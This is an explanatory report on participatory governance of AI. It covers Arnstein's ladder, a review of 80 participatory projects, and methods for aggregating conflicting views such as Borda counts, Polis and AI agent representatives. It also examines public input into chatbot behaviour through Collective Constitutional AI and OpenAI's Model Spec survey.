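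| Format | What participants usually do | Usual rung |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Answer questions that the team wrote | Consultation |
| Workshop | Discuss a design and suggest changes | Consultation |
| Co-design | Create possible designs with the developers | Partnership, if the developers have to reach agreement with them |
| Advisory council | Comment on plans over months or years | Placation |
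| Citizens' assembly | Study an issue and vote on recommendations | Placation, unless the sponsor has agreed to be bound |
| Standing board with a veto | Approve or block a release or a major change | Delegated power |

AI companies mostly use surveys and forums to learn what the public wants from chatbots. Advisory councils include Amsterdam's Participation Council, which advised the city on its welfare screening model. The Snohomish assembly also belongs at placation, though its members took the process very seriously. Council member Jared Mead told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt every recommendation, but that he would be disappointed if it merely filed them away. The council recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*).

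Arnstein admits that the ladder is a simplification. Real life might have 150 rungs, and neither officials nor citizens are a single bloc. The ladder also ranks participation by how much power people have, with no separate measure of what they have power over. This matters for AI because a board that could veto the wording of a notice would rank above an assembly that advises on whether to build the system at all.

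### What 80 AI projects let people decide

Delgado and colleagues separate who takes part from how much power they get. They ask why a project involves people, what is open to discussion, who takes part and in what form. For each question, they place the project in one of four modes: consulting stakeholders, including them in deliberation, collaborating with them, or letting them own the process.

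To see how AI projects compared, the researchers searched the ACM Digital Library, a large computing archive, and the proceedings of leading AI conferences. They kept 80 papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods, and excluded papers that only recommended or criticised participation. Two of the researchers coded each paper with the framework and settled disagreements by discussion.

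| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let participants influence the user interface | 80 |
| Involved them in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took their input on the model, such as its features, objective or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Let them rule out AI as a solution | 0 |
| Had project leaders choose the participants | 74 |
| Worked with the same participants more than once | 18 |
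| Involved community members throughout the project | 3 |

Most of the projects therefore consulted people about details after someone else had made the main decisions. In a typical project on a welfare model, claimants might improve the wording of the letter that announces an investigation, but they would not discuss how many innocent people the office may investigate.

The zero in the table may partly reflect what the review covered. The researchers searched for papers about designing AI systems, so they would probably have missed a project in which residents rejected AI at the start. The review also left out most work published outside computing conferences, such as reports by policy institutes, and it dates from 2023. It is still good evidence about the academic projects that called themselves participatory, which had more reason than most to share decisions.

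The interviews suggest why they did not. Company researchers had to fit participation to targets set by senior management, and academics had to publish quickly and fund students. Some teams trained a model on people's stated preferences and used it to vote on their behalf. In the resource allocation project, however, many participants' priorities changed as they answered the questions, so a model trained on the early answers would have been out of date by the end.

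### The charge of participation washing

Critics accuse an organisation of participation washing when it presents weak or one-sided involvement as real participation. The charge comes from Sloane and colleagues, and *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) discusses it. It is serious because weak participation can leave affected people worse off than no participation.

Arnstein wrote that participation without power "allows the powerholders to claim that all sides were considered". Suppose the welfare office holds two workshops with claimants, ignores their objections and launches its model. It can now tell the press, the courts and the city council that it consulted the community. Claimants who object later will hear that they have had their say. Those who attended have given their time and knowledge to a system they opposed, and politicians may see less need for rules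 that would have bound the office.

Birhane and colleagues cite a colonial precedent in which British administrators in 1920s Africa ruled through local chiefs and used the appearance of participation to claim legitimacy. They also show how broadly the term "participation" can be applied in AI. More than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries helped label ImageNet, a set of about 14 million images for training and testing models, but they had no say in its purpose.

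Defenders of limited participation usually begin with the time and money that participation takes. One person interviewed by Delgado and colleagues said that it often meant two hours, which they argued was "better than nothing". Even supporters of shared power accept that it is expensive. In *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, a researcher working in Malawi reports that travel, translation and pay for governance meetings exceed typical AI development budgets. The article presents this spending as protection against building a system that people will reject.

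An agency responding to a flood cannot wait for a board's monthly meeting, but a welfare office planning a model for next year has time to consult the board. For emergencies, the board could approve rules beforehand and later review how officials used them.

Defenders also say that ordinary people know too little about AI. Several of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees found that participants could not discuss design choices until someone explained their consequences. The Snohomish assembly suggests that organisers can provide much of this knowledge. Its members ranged from AI professionals to people who did not know what a large language model was. Mead told Barrett and Greene that by the end the members probably knew more about AI than the council members who would vote on their proposals, though he had backed the project and so is not a neutral witness. Experts also need to learn from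 ordinary people, because some of the relevant knowledge is about those people's lives.

Arnstein's own example from Denver shows that consultation can give planners knowledge they lack. Local shops overcharged poor residents, and planners assumed the residents needed lessons in how to shop. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The residents had no veto, but the planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

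Another argument for leaving the decision with officials is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a county council but not 29 people chosen by lottery. This is a good reason for an assembly only to advise an elected body on general policy. It is a weaker reason for denying claimants a veto over a system that may wrongly cut off their income, because elected majorities can easily overlook small groups. The argument doesn't apply to private companies, because voters don't choose their managers.

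Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, recommend giving communities veto rights and shared checkpoints throughout a system's life. They based this partly on four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates. The participants argued that affected communities should hold the power, but the team did not recruit the communities themselves.

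The replies justify consultation in many projects, as long as officials are willing to change their plans, but they do not justify calling it shared power. A reasonable test is whether the organisation can name something it changed because of what participants said, or explain in writing why it changed nothing.

### Pay, translation and honest terms

Developers and others who are paid to attend often expect affected people to attend unpaid. Arnstein quotes a woman who was tired of surveys because "nothing ever happens", while the interviewer earned $3 an hour and her own washing went undone. In Snohomish, members received $500 for about 40 hours, or about $12.50 an hour, and the organisers provided childcare. A participant in Mushkani and colleagues' workshops said monthly meetings were sustainable only if the budget covered childcare and travel. A team that recruits welfare claimants should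 check beforehand that the payment will not reduce their benefits.

Translation affects who can take part. Pupils at public schools in Everett, the county's largest city, speak more than 50 languages, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. No panel of 40 can work in all of them, but an organiser can find out which languages the affected people speak, send invitations in those languages and pay interpreters for the meetings. Few people who need an interpreter will come if the invitation is only in English.

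People need to know how much influence they will have before they agree to take part. According to the article on the OECD's site, organisations should say whether they are collecting views for somebody else's decision or giving participants binding authority. For the welfare model, an honest invitation might say that members will advise on the error limit and the appeals process, that the director will decide by 1 June and answer each recommendation in writing, and that the city has already decided to run a pilot. Some people would decline on those terms, and they should be able to do so before giving up three weekends.

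Participants also need to know what is already in place and what else is possible. Several Snohomish members were surprised to learn at the assembly that the county already used AI tools, including one that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. In the surveys Arnstein describes, poor mothers asked most often for small playgrounds. Most did not know their options, and Arnstein thought they might have chosen differently if they had known that free health insurance was one of them.

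## Combining conflicting views into one decision

The people a team consults usually give it conflicting views, and it cannot follow them all. Members of the Snohomish assembly, for example, disagreed about what error rate to allow, but the county can set only one limit. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) point out in *WeBuildAI* that people who agree wholeheartedly on moral principles still tend to disagree about the metrics, thresholds and trade-offs that an algorithm needs. More discussion of principles may therefore not resolve these disagreements.

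Aggregation is any rule or procedure that turns many people's differing views into one result. Researchers have tried four main kinds for AI systems:

| Procedure | What people provide | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Voting by preference models | Choices between pairs of options, from which software learns each person's priorities | A ranking of the options in each new case |
| Consensus across opinion groups | Short statements, and votes on other people's statements | Statements ranked by their support across groups |
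| Drafting and a final vote | Opinions, comments on a draft, and a vote | A short policy and its level of support |
| Representation by AI agents | An interview with an agent | A policy or budget that the agents have discussed |

### Voting with models of people's priorities

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations that feed people, and volunteers deliver it. Staff made the matches by hand, sometimes more than 100 in a day, and often chose whatever was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas seemed fairer but might mean longer drives for the volunteers.

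Lee and colleagues spent a year helping 23 participants design an algorithm to recommend a recipient for each donation. Three worked for the nonprofit, eight came from recipient organisations, and the rest were volunteers and donors. Each participant chose between two imaginary recipients 40 to 50 times. The recipients differed on factors such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since their last donation. Software used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed every stage, ten preferred the model the software learned and five preferred their own rule.

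When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. A Borda count then combines the rankings. If there are *m* options, the option in position *k* in a ranking gets *m* − *k* points, so with three options the first gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0. Suppose one model ranks the options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Option a gets 2 points, b gets 3 and c gets 1, so b wins. A staff member sees the twelve highest-scoring recipients and makes the final choice.

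All but one participant thought that the weight of a vote should depend on the voter's role. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each of the three staff members therefore had about five times as much influence as each person from a recipient organisation.

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those the staff had made. The results in *WeBuildAI* favour the algorithm on both fairness and distance:

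| Measure | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

This was a simulation, so it could not show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips. The researchers compared the algorithm only with the staff's choices and random selection. An algorithm that two engineers wrote in a week might have done as well, because much of the old inequality came from busy staff choosing recipients they remembered. The evidence that participation itself helped comes mainly from interviews, in which participants said they trusted the algorithm and the nonprofit more. Staff had assumed that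 volunteers cared most about short drives, but they learned from the models that volunteers' priorities varied widely.

One difficulty with the method is that people's priorities depend on how they are asked. One staff member thought about daily operations and emphasised travel time when she chose between pairs of recipients, but emphasised income and poverty when she wrote a scoring rule. The learned models also varied in accuracy, predicting between 56% and 94% of a participant's choices on new pairs. Random guessing would get 50%, so a model at the bottom of that range represents its participant poorly.

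The Borda count has its own weakness, which is that adding a third option can change the order of the other two. Suppose that three models prefer food pantry A and two prefer pantry B. With only these options, A wins by 3 points to 2. Then pantry C opens. The first three models rank the pantries A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. Now A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins, although every model still ranks A and B in the same order as before. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the Borda count for systems that combine models from many contributors, but its researchers have not tried it. Anyone who tries it should check how much the results depend on which options are listed.

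Lee and colleagues explain that the people who ate the food did not take part because they knew little about the service and the nonprofit did not have their contact details. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them, which carries the same risk as asking non-claimants to speak for welfare claimants.

### Looking for agreement across groups

In an ordinary majority vote, a small group can lose every time. Polis, an online platform that informed Taiwan's national policy on ridesharing, ranks statements in a way that makes this less likely. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's. The software sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement, and multiplies these shares to score the statement. The score is low if agreement is low in any one group.

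The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the estimate for each group as:

(agree + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added numbers affect the estimate most when few people have voted. With no votes the estimate is 1/2, and with a single vote in favour it is 2/3 instead of 1.

Suppose a city asks 100 residents about its welfare screening model, and the software sorts them into one group of 80 and another of 20. Everyone votes on two statements. Statement 1 would let the office investigate anyone the model flags. Statement 2 would require a caseworker to read the file first.

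| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree in the group of 80 | 76 | 56 |
| Agree in the group of 20 | 4 | 14 |
| Share of all votes | 80% | 70% |
| Estimate for the group of 80 | 77/82 = 0.94 | 57/82 = 0.70 |
| Estimate for the group of 20 | 5/22 = 0.23 | 15/22 = 0.68 |
| Group consensus | 0.21 | 0.47 |

Statement 1 wins on raw votes and statement 2 wins on group consensus. An organiser who had already seen the votes could pick whichever rule gave the answer they preferred, so the city should announce the rule before voting starts.

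Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. The groups are usually fixed in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. In the welfare example, this rule also favours statement 2, by 70% to 20%. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that Remesh's rule and Polis's can disagree. Take groups of 70 and 30, and a statement that 60 of the 100 people support. If 60% of each group agrees, Polis's product (without the added numbers) is 0.36. If all 30 members of the small group agree but only 30 of the other 70 do, the product rises to 0.43, even though most of the larger group does not support the statement. On Remesh's rule, the score falls from 60% to 43%.

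Multiplying also gives small groups a near veto. If 95 people support a statement and the software treats the five who oppose it as a group, the score is about 0.14, lower than that of statement 1 above. The Computational Democracy Project intends this as protection against the tyranny of the majority. That protection is welcome when the five are the people the model scores, but the formula gives the same protection to five people who oppose testing the model for bias.

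The score also depends on how the software draws the groups. Blair and colleagues applied the Polis method to survey data in which 2,836 French voters said which of the 12 candidates in the 2007 presidential election they approved of. Of these voters, 47% approved of François Bayrou, a centrist whose supporters held varied views. The method ranked him 11th and gave first place to a candidate whose supporters were fewer and less varied.

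Most participants see only some of the statements, and the missing votes make the problem worse. In the public Polis datasets, the median conversation has only 15.5% of the possible votes. When Blair and colleagues removed votes from the French data to imitate Polis, the method's rankings at low voting rates tended to run opposite to its rankings from the full data. Their alternative avoids fixed groups. To score a statement, it uses every other statement in turn to split the participants into supporters and opponents, measures how well the scored statement does on both sides, and averages the results. These rankings stayed stable with few votes. The test used elections instead of online discussions, but it gives organisers good reason to check whether a winning statement still wins when the groups change.

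Critics also worry that vague statements will win because each side can read them in its own way. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) examined four Polis datasets and found no significant link between ambiguity and support from both sides. But even a clear statement can leave the decision open. In a Seattle discussion of a $15 minimum wage, the top statement under the Polis method was a prediction that customers would have to pay more. People on both sides could accept this and still disagree about whether to raise the wage.

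Some decisions can include more than one view. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) develops a method for choosing a set of statements that represents participants proportionally, so that a minority view can appear beside the majority's. The method is better suited to a report to a city council than to setting an error limit, which has to be a single number.

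### Drafting a policy and voting on it

Another approach is to write a policy from people's opinions, revise it and ask the public to vote on the result. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, tried this with the US public on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. The process, which OpenAI supported through a programme on democratic input, had five steps:

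1. A representative group of 200 to 300 people learned about the issue on Remesh, wrote their views and voted on each other's.
2. Software picked the responses whose lowest support in any demographic group was highest. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, turned them into 30 to 40 possible clauses, and the organisers chose 7 to 15 of these as a first draft.
3. Experts suggested changes. Doctors, for example, objected that "trusted sources" was undefined, so the organisers added a ranking of medical sources with the guidelines of medical societies at the top.
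4. A second public group commented on the draft, and the organisers revised it again.
5. About 1,000 people read the final policy, with arguments for and against it, and voted.

Each run took about two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000, which appears to cover only recruiting participants. Konya and colleagues say that a citizens' assembly can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Support was 75% for the policy on medical advice, 78% for vaccines and 81% for wars and conflicts. In every demographic group they measured, at least 70% supported each policy. Even the vaccine policy was supported by at least 72% of each of the three political groups: Democrats, Republicans and independents.

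These figures are high for divisive subjects, but they may be somewhat too high. The participants were more excited about AI than Americans in a Pew survey, and people who were excited about AI were more likely to support the policies. Konya and colleagues estimate that true support could be 10% lower in the worst case. The voters also considered only one draft, so the result does not show whether they would have preferred a different one. Someone also has to decide how much support is enough. The Snohomish assembly required 80%, which only the policy on wars and conflicts would have met.

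The organisers had a great deal of influence at every step. They wrote the educational material, found experts through their personal networks, and discarded more than half of the clauses. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that biased or ignorant organisers could damage the process, and suggest standard procedures and more transparency. Publishing the discarded clauses would be an easy first step. The method is also designed to find points of consensus, so it doesn't directly resolve cases where people disagree and the team must still choose. For example, an assistant either gives a user the dose of a dangerous drug or refuses, and there may be no wording that both sides accept.

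### Sending an AI agent to the discussion

Each of these procedures takes people's time, and most take more of it for every new question. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested a way to reduce this burden. An AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. A separate AI model drafts a policy and revises it during the discussion.

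The researchers first ran the process with simulated people. In 1,000 discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents, the simulated people agreed at the earliest point the process allowed. The researchers wanted real conflict, so they switched to dividing a fixed budget among four priorities, where more money for one meant less for the others. On privacy, for instance, the simulated people had to divide the money among consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

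The researchers measured an agent's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one its person wanted. They added up the differences across the four priorities, halved the total and subtracted it from 100. If a person wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10% and the group chose 25% for each, the differences add up to 40, so the similarity is 80. Across 5,947 simulated deliberations, the instructions people gave their agents made a clear difference:

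| Change | Effect on influence |
|---|---|
| Writing longer messages | Increased it |
| Being less cooperative | Increased it |
| Stating the person's preferences in numbers | Increased it |
| Exaggerating those numbers | Increased it, but by less than honest numbers did |
| Using more logic and fewer personal stories | No significant effect |

Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Of the five models, agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large had the least.

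In a second set of 6,000 deliberations, which used only Google's Gemini models, having an agent in the discussion brought the group's budget an average of 6.2 points closer to what the person wanted. Every ten extra words per message added another 0.36 points. At that rate, an agent told to write 100 words per message instead of 5 would gain about 3.4 points, more than half the average benefit of having an agent at all. People who know this could tell their agents to write longer messages, and those who don't would lose influence. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but have not tested it. A limit on message length would be just as easy to try.

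The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 746 people in the US, having published their hypotheses beforehand. Each person tried three processes in random order: speaking directly in a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. On a scale of 1 to 10, participants rated direct discussion 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9 and the single model 6.1.

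Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure matches the questionnaire people answered after each process, but when they compared the three processes side by side at the end, the agents closed only about 58% of the satisfaction gap. The difference in perceived fairness between the agents and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

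These results suggest that agents collect views better than a single model does. They are weaker evidence that agents could replace a meeting between people, because the other speakers in the direct discussion were all AI agents. When asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, participants were evenly split. Participants could also feel satisfied without being well represented. They generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one said the agent had been "steamrolled", and 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system. People also have less opportunity to learn when an agent represents them. They changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 points after sending an agent, compared with 15.4 points after speaking for themselves.

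### Who sets the question, and when a count should not decide

In all four procedures, somebody chose the question in advance. Participants in the food project could decide how much poverty should matter compared with distance, but the researchers had already used earlier interviews to select the factors. Konya and colleagues fixed both the issue and the public they wanted to represent before the first dialogue. The DeepMind agents could divide a budget among four priorities but could not add a fifth. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), which examines an algorithm for assigning students to schools, argues that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of such systems.

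If a welfare office asks residents only which error rate its model should have, they cannot say that it should not use a model. It would be better to include that option on the ballot and let residents propose others before the vote. This takes longer, and residents may propose options that the office cannot afford, but the office can publish the cost beside each one.

Participants can also help choose the rule itself. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for allocating money to local projects, participants decide together how to balance individual votes against shared values before the algorithm runs. The researchers in the food project also asked participants how to weight each group's votes, but then had to combine 15 different answers, which they did by taking the average. Someone always has to choose the first rule, so the organiser should at least explain that choice and show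 whether another common rule would have changed the result.

Some questions should not be decided by counting votes. Suppose 85% of residents agree to let the city's welfare model use foreign nationality as a sign of fraud. The other 15% may include nearly everyone who would face extra investigations because of it. Majority support does not give the city a right to treat people this way.

Group consensus protects a small number of affected people only if they vote as a group that the software can detect. Three affected residents among 100 could easily be scattered across larger groups. Lee and colleagues suggest that democratic control of an algorithm should stay within principles that everyone accepts, but they do not say who would set those limits. Konya and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare their finished policies with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found no conflicts. This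 is a useful extra check, but a short policy can be worded consistently with the Declaration and still lead to unfair treatment in a particular case.

Applying the limits before the vote is safer and follows Van de Poel's idea of setting a minimum for each value. The welfare office could rule out the use of nationality and guarantee every applicant a human review, then let participants decide how many wrongful investigations to tolerate and what to spend on preventing them. However, officials could call anything they dislike a violation of rights and keep it off the ballot. The office should therefore publish a reason for each option it excludes, and a court or another independent body should be able to overrule the exclusion.

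## Public input into how chatbots behave

The developer of a chatbot must choose its default behaviour on subjects such as medicine, elections, sex and religion, for users in many countries. These users are harder to consult than the people scored by a welfare office's model, most of whom the office can find in its own files. Some companies now publish these defaults, and a few have asked outsiders to help set them.

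### Behaviour documents and how they enter training

A behaviour document is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. Two prominent examples are OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Someone who gets a strange answer can use such a document to check whether the developer intended it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which apply whatever the user wants, from defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. A hard rule forbids the assistant from helping anyone build a bomb. By default, the assistant should not insult people, but it should usually go along with a user who asks for a comic insult.

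Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, used a list of principles to train a model, broadly as follows:

1. Developers assemble a large set of prompts, and a model writes two answers to each.
2. A second model, the grader, receives a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful" and picks the answer that fits it better.
3. The developers use these choices to train a preference model, which can score any answer.
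4. The chatbot learns through trial and error to write answers that score well.

When a grader marks a chatbot's answers against written principles, anyone who changes the principles changes the standard for marking. Anthropic says in the current version of *Claude's Constitution* that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour and that all its other training guidance should be consistent with it. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people and uses various training techniques to produce the behaviour it describes.

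Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as the documents say. OpenAI usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and no training process can cover every situation. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average, and that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's Spec 79% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both. The audit mainly used each developer's own model to judge that developer's answers, which may have raised the scores. Public input can fail because the company does not change the text or because the model does not follow the new wording.

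### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the American public to write a constitution for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say the resulting model was, to their knowledge, the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

The 1,002 participants were a representative sample of US adults by age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced confused and off-topic statements. The filter probably excluded a large part of the population, since only 58% of Americans in a survey that March had heard of ChatGPT.

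Participants used Polis, the platform described in the previous section. The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution, and participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then turned these into a constitution:

1. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to put into practice, which left 275.
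2. The researchers ranked the 275 by group consensus, Polis's measure of support across opinion groups, and kept the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. Anthropic's constitution also contained 95.
3. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction to the grader. "AI should be respectful", for example, became the instruction quoted above.

These steps gave the organisers a good deal of influence. Anthropic lists its judgement calls in a post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, and accepts that reasonable people could disagree with them. For instance, it removed a statement that would have barred people with criminal records from using AI. The votes were also sparse. The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes on 275 statements, about 14% of the possible total. Blair and colleagues found that Polis rankings can be unreliable when most votes are missing,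 so the same concern applies here.

The public constitution and Anthropic's shared about half of their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on giving all sides of a question. It also included principles in favour of answers that are easy to understand and suit people with disabilities, whereas Anthropic's discouraged discrimination but did not focus specifically on accessibility. More than half of the public principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on preventing bad behaviour.

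The opinion groups agreed on most statements, but the method discarded those that divided them. One rejected statement would have put the common good above individual rights, and another would have put individual liberty above collective welfare. The model therefore had no public guidance on such conflicts. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between the adopted principles.

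To test the effect of the public text, the researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. Huang and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from people's choices between models (Elo rating) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
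| Harmlessness, from people's choices between models (Elo rating) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The public text did not make the model less capable. On harmlessness, Anthropic's version scored 22 Elo points higher, which means that people would prefer it about 53% of the time. The paper calls this difference barely statistically significant, while Anthropic's post reports no significant difference.

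The bias test measures whether the model falls back on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. Anthropic describes the overall difference in bias as "clear but small".

The models also handled controversial questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists accept that it happened, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model seems to have declined political opinion questions more often. Both of the public model's behaviors are consistent with a constitution that values objectivity.

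The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They also trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic later said was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. The experiment may therefore have understated how much a public constitution can change a model.

There is little sign that Anthropic carried the method into later models. For Claude 3, in 2024, it added one of the project's principles, to encourage respect for disability rights. Anthropic's summary of Claude 4's training mentions Constitutional AI and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but not public input.

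### OpenAI's survey of 2025

Silicon Republic reported that OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team in January 2024, after giving ten grants for experiments in democratic input. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people then informed some changes to the Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes the larger exercise that followed.

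About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects without reading the Spec. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their ranking. Three of the answers represented different opinions about how a chatbot should respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

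One prompt in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to know how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants favoured criteria that included both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that did not scold the user. It would be hard to write an answer that fully met both.

OpenAI compared these preferences with the Spec by giving the Spec's text to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and having it rank the same four answers. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

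The 80% figure is encouraging, but it measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI points out that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. That training might partly explain why the model agreed with participants. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, one could conclude little about the Spec itself from the figure.

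The researchers used two methods to look for changes that would reduce the disagreements. In one, a reasoning model proposed new wording and kept whatever brought the rankings closer to the participants' own. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted the changes. For one conversation, the researcher recognised that people would want the assistant to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. However, reading every response by hand would become impractical with many more participants.

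Proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review, which considered safety policy, planned products and risks that the survey could not reveal. The company was less willing to change the rules with the highest authority. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives the outcome of three proposals:

| Subject | What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision |
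|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | A clearer rule | Adopted: the assistant may write it whatever the topic, politician or party |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | More freedom to produce it | Refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Permission | Deferred until the company had done more research and product work on safeguards |

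LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, gives the same account. The exercise changed the published text, as the adopted wording appears in OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025. That version allows the assistant to write a speech explaining why voters should choose a candidate, but not a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. It still restricts erotica.

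The change was modest because the old rule already allowed general persuasive political content, and the new wording mainly made clear that the subject did not matter. OpenAI accepted this clarification but refused the proposal that would have reversed its position.

### The limits of OpenAI's method

OpenAI required participants to read English, although they could write their explanations in their own language. This excluded most of the world's population and probably favoured more educated people in countries where English is a second language. Such participants may differ from their neighbours in their views on sex, religion or politics. Translating the prompts and answers would correct this, but adding more English readers would not.

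The company also chose the prompts, basing them on 12 parts of the Spec that Hitzig and colleagues list, including those on fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation. This was a sensible way to find where people disagreed with the existing text. It was less suited to finding subjects the Spec had missed, because participants could comment only on the situations they were shown. Participants in Anthropic's experiment had more freedom, and their emphasis on accessibility shows why that can matter.

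A third weakness is that participants never saw the final proposals. Someone who preferred one answer about a particular politician may not have wanted a general rule about all politicians. OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what participants meant. It could have asked them, since 685 of the original participants returned for the follow-up study that Hitzig and colleagues published in January 2026. A similar group could have compared the old and new wording and seen how each would change the chatbot's answers.

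Participants also judged each answer on its own. They could support erotica for adults without considering how well a chatbot can detect that a user is a child, or support tailored political messages without considering what would happen if a campaign sent millions of them. A short briefing on these risks might have changed some rankings.

The follow-up study tested how well the participants' criteria predicted preferences for new answers. After cleaning, the data contained around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The researchers scored new answers to 140 of the prompts against these criteria, and 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, ranked the answers. Given a pair of answers, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the group's average ranking on about 75% of pairs.

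A single default can suit the average participant but disappoint many others. Hitzig and colleagues published the full set of criteria, including those that conflict, and a shorter set with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that the shorter set often reflects the group's dominant views. The shorter set would be easier to train on, but a developer who used only that set would lose most of the information about who disagreed and why.

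### Anthropic's turn to experts and moral traditions

On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. It is 84 pages long (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*) and explains the reasons for the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The earlier constitution was a list of 58 principles.

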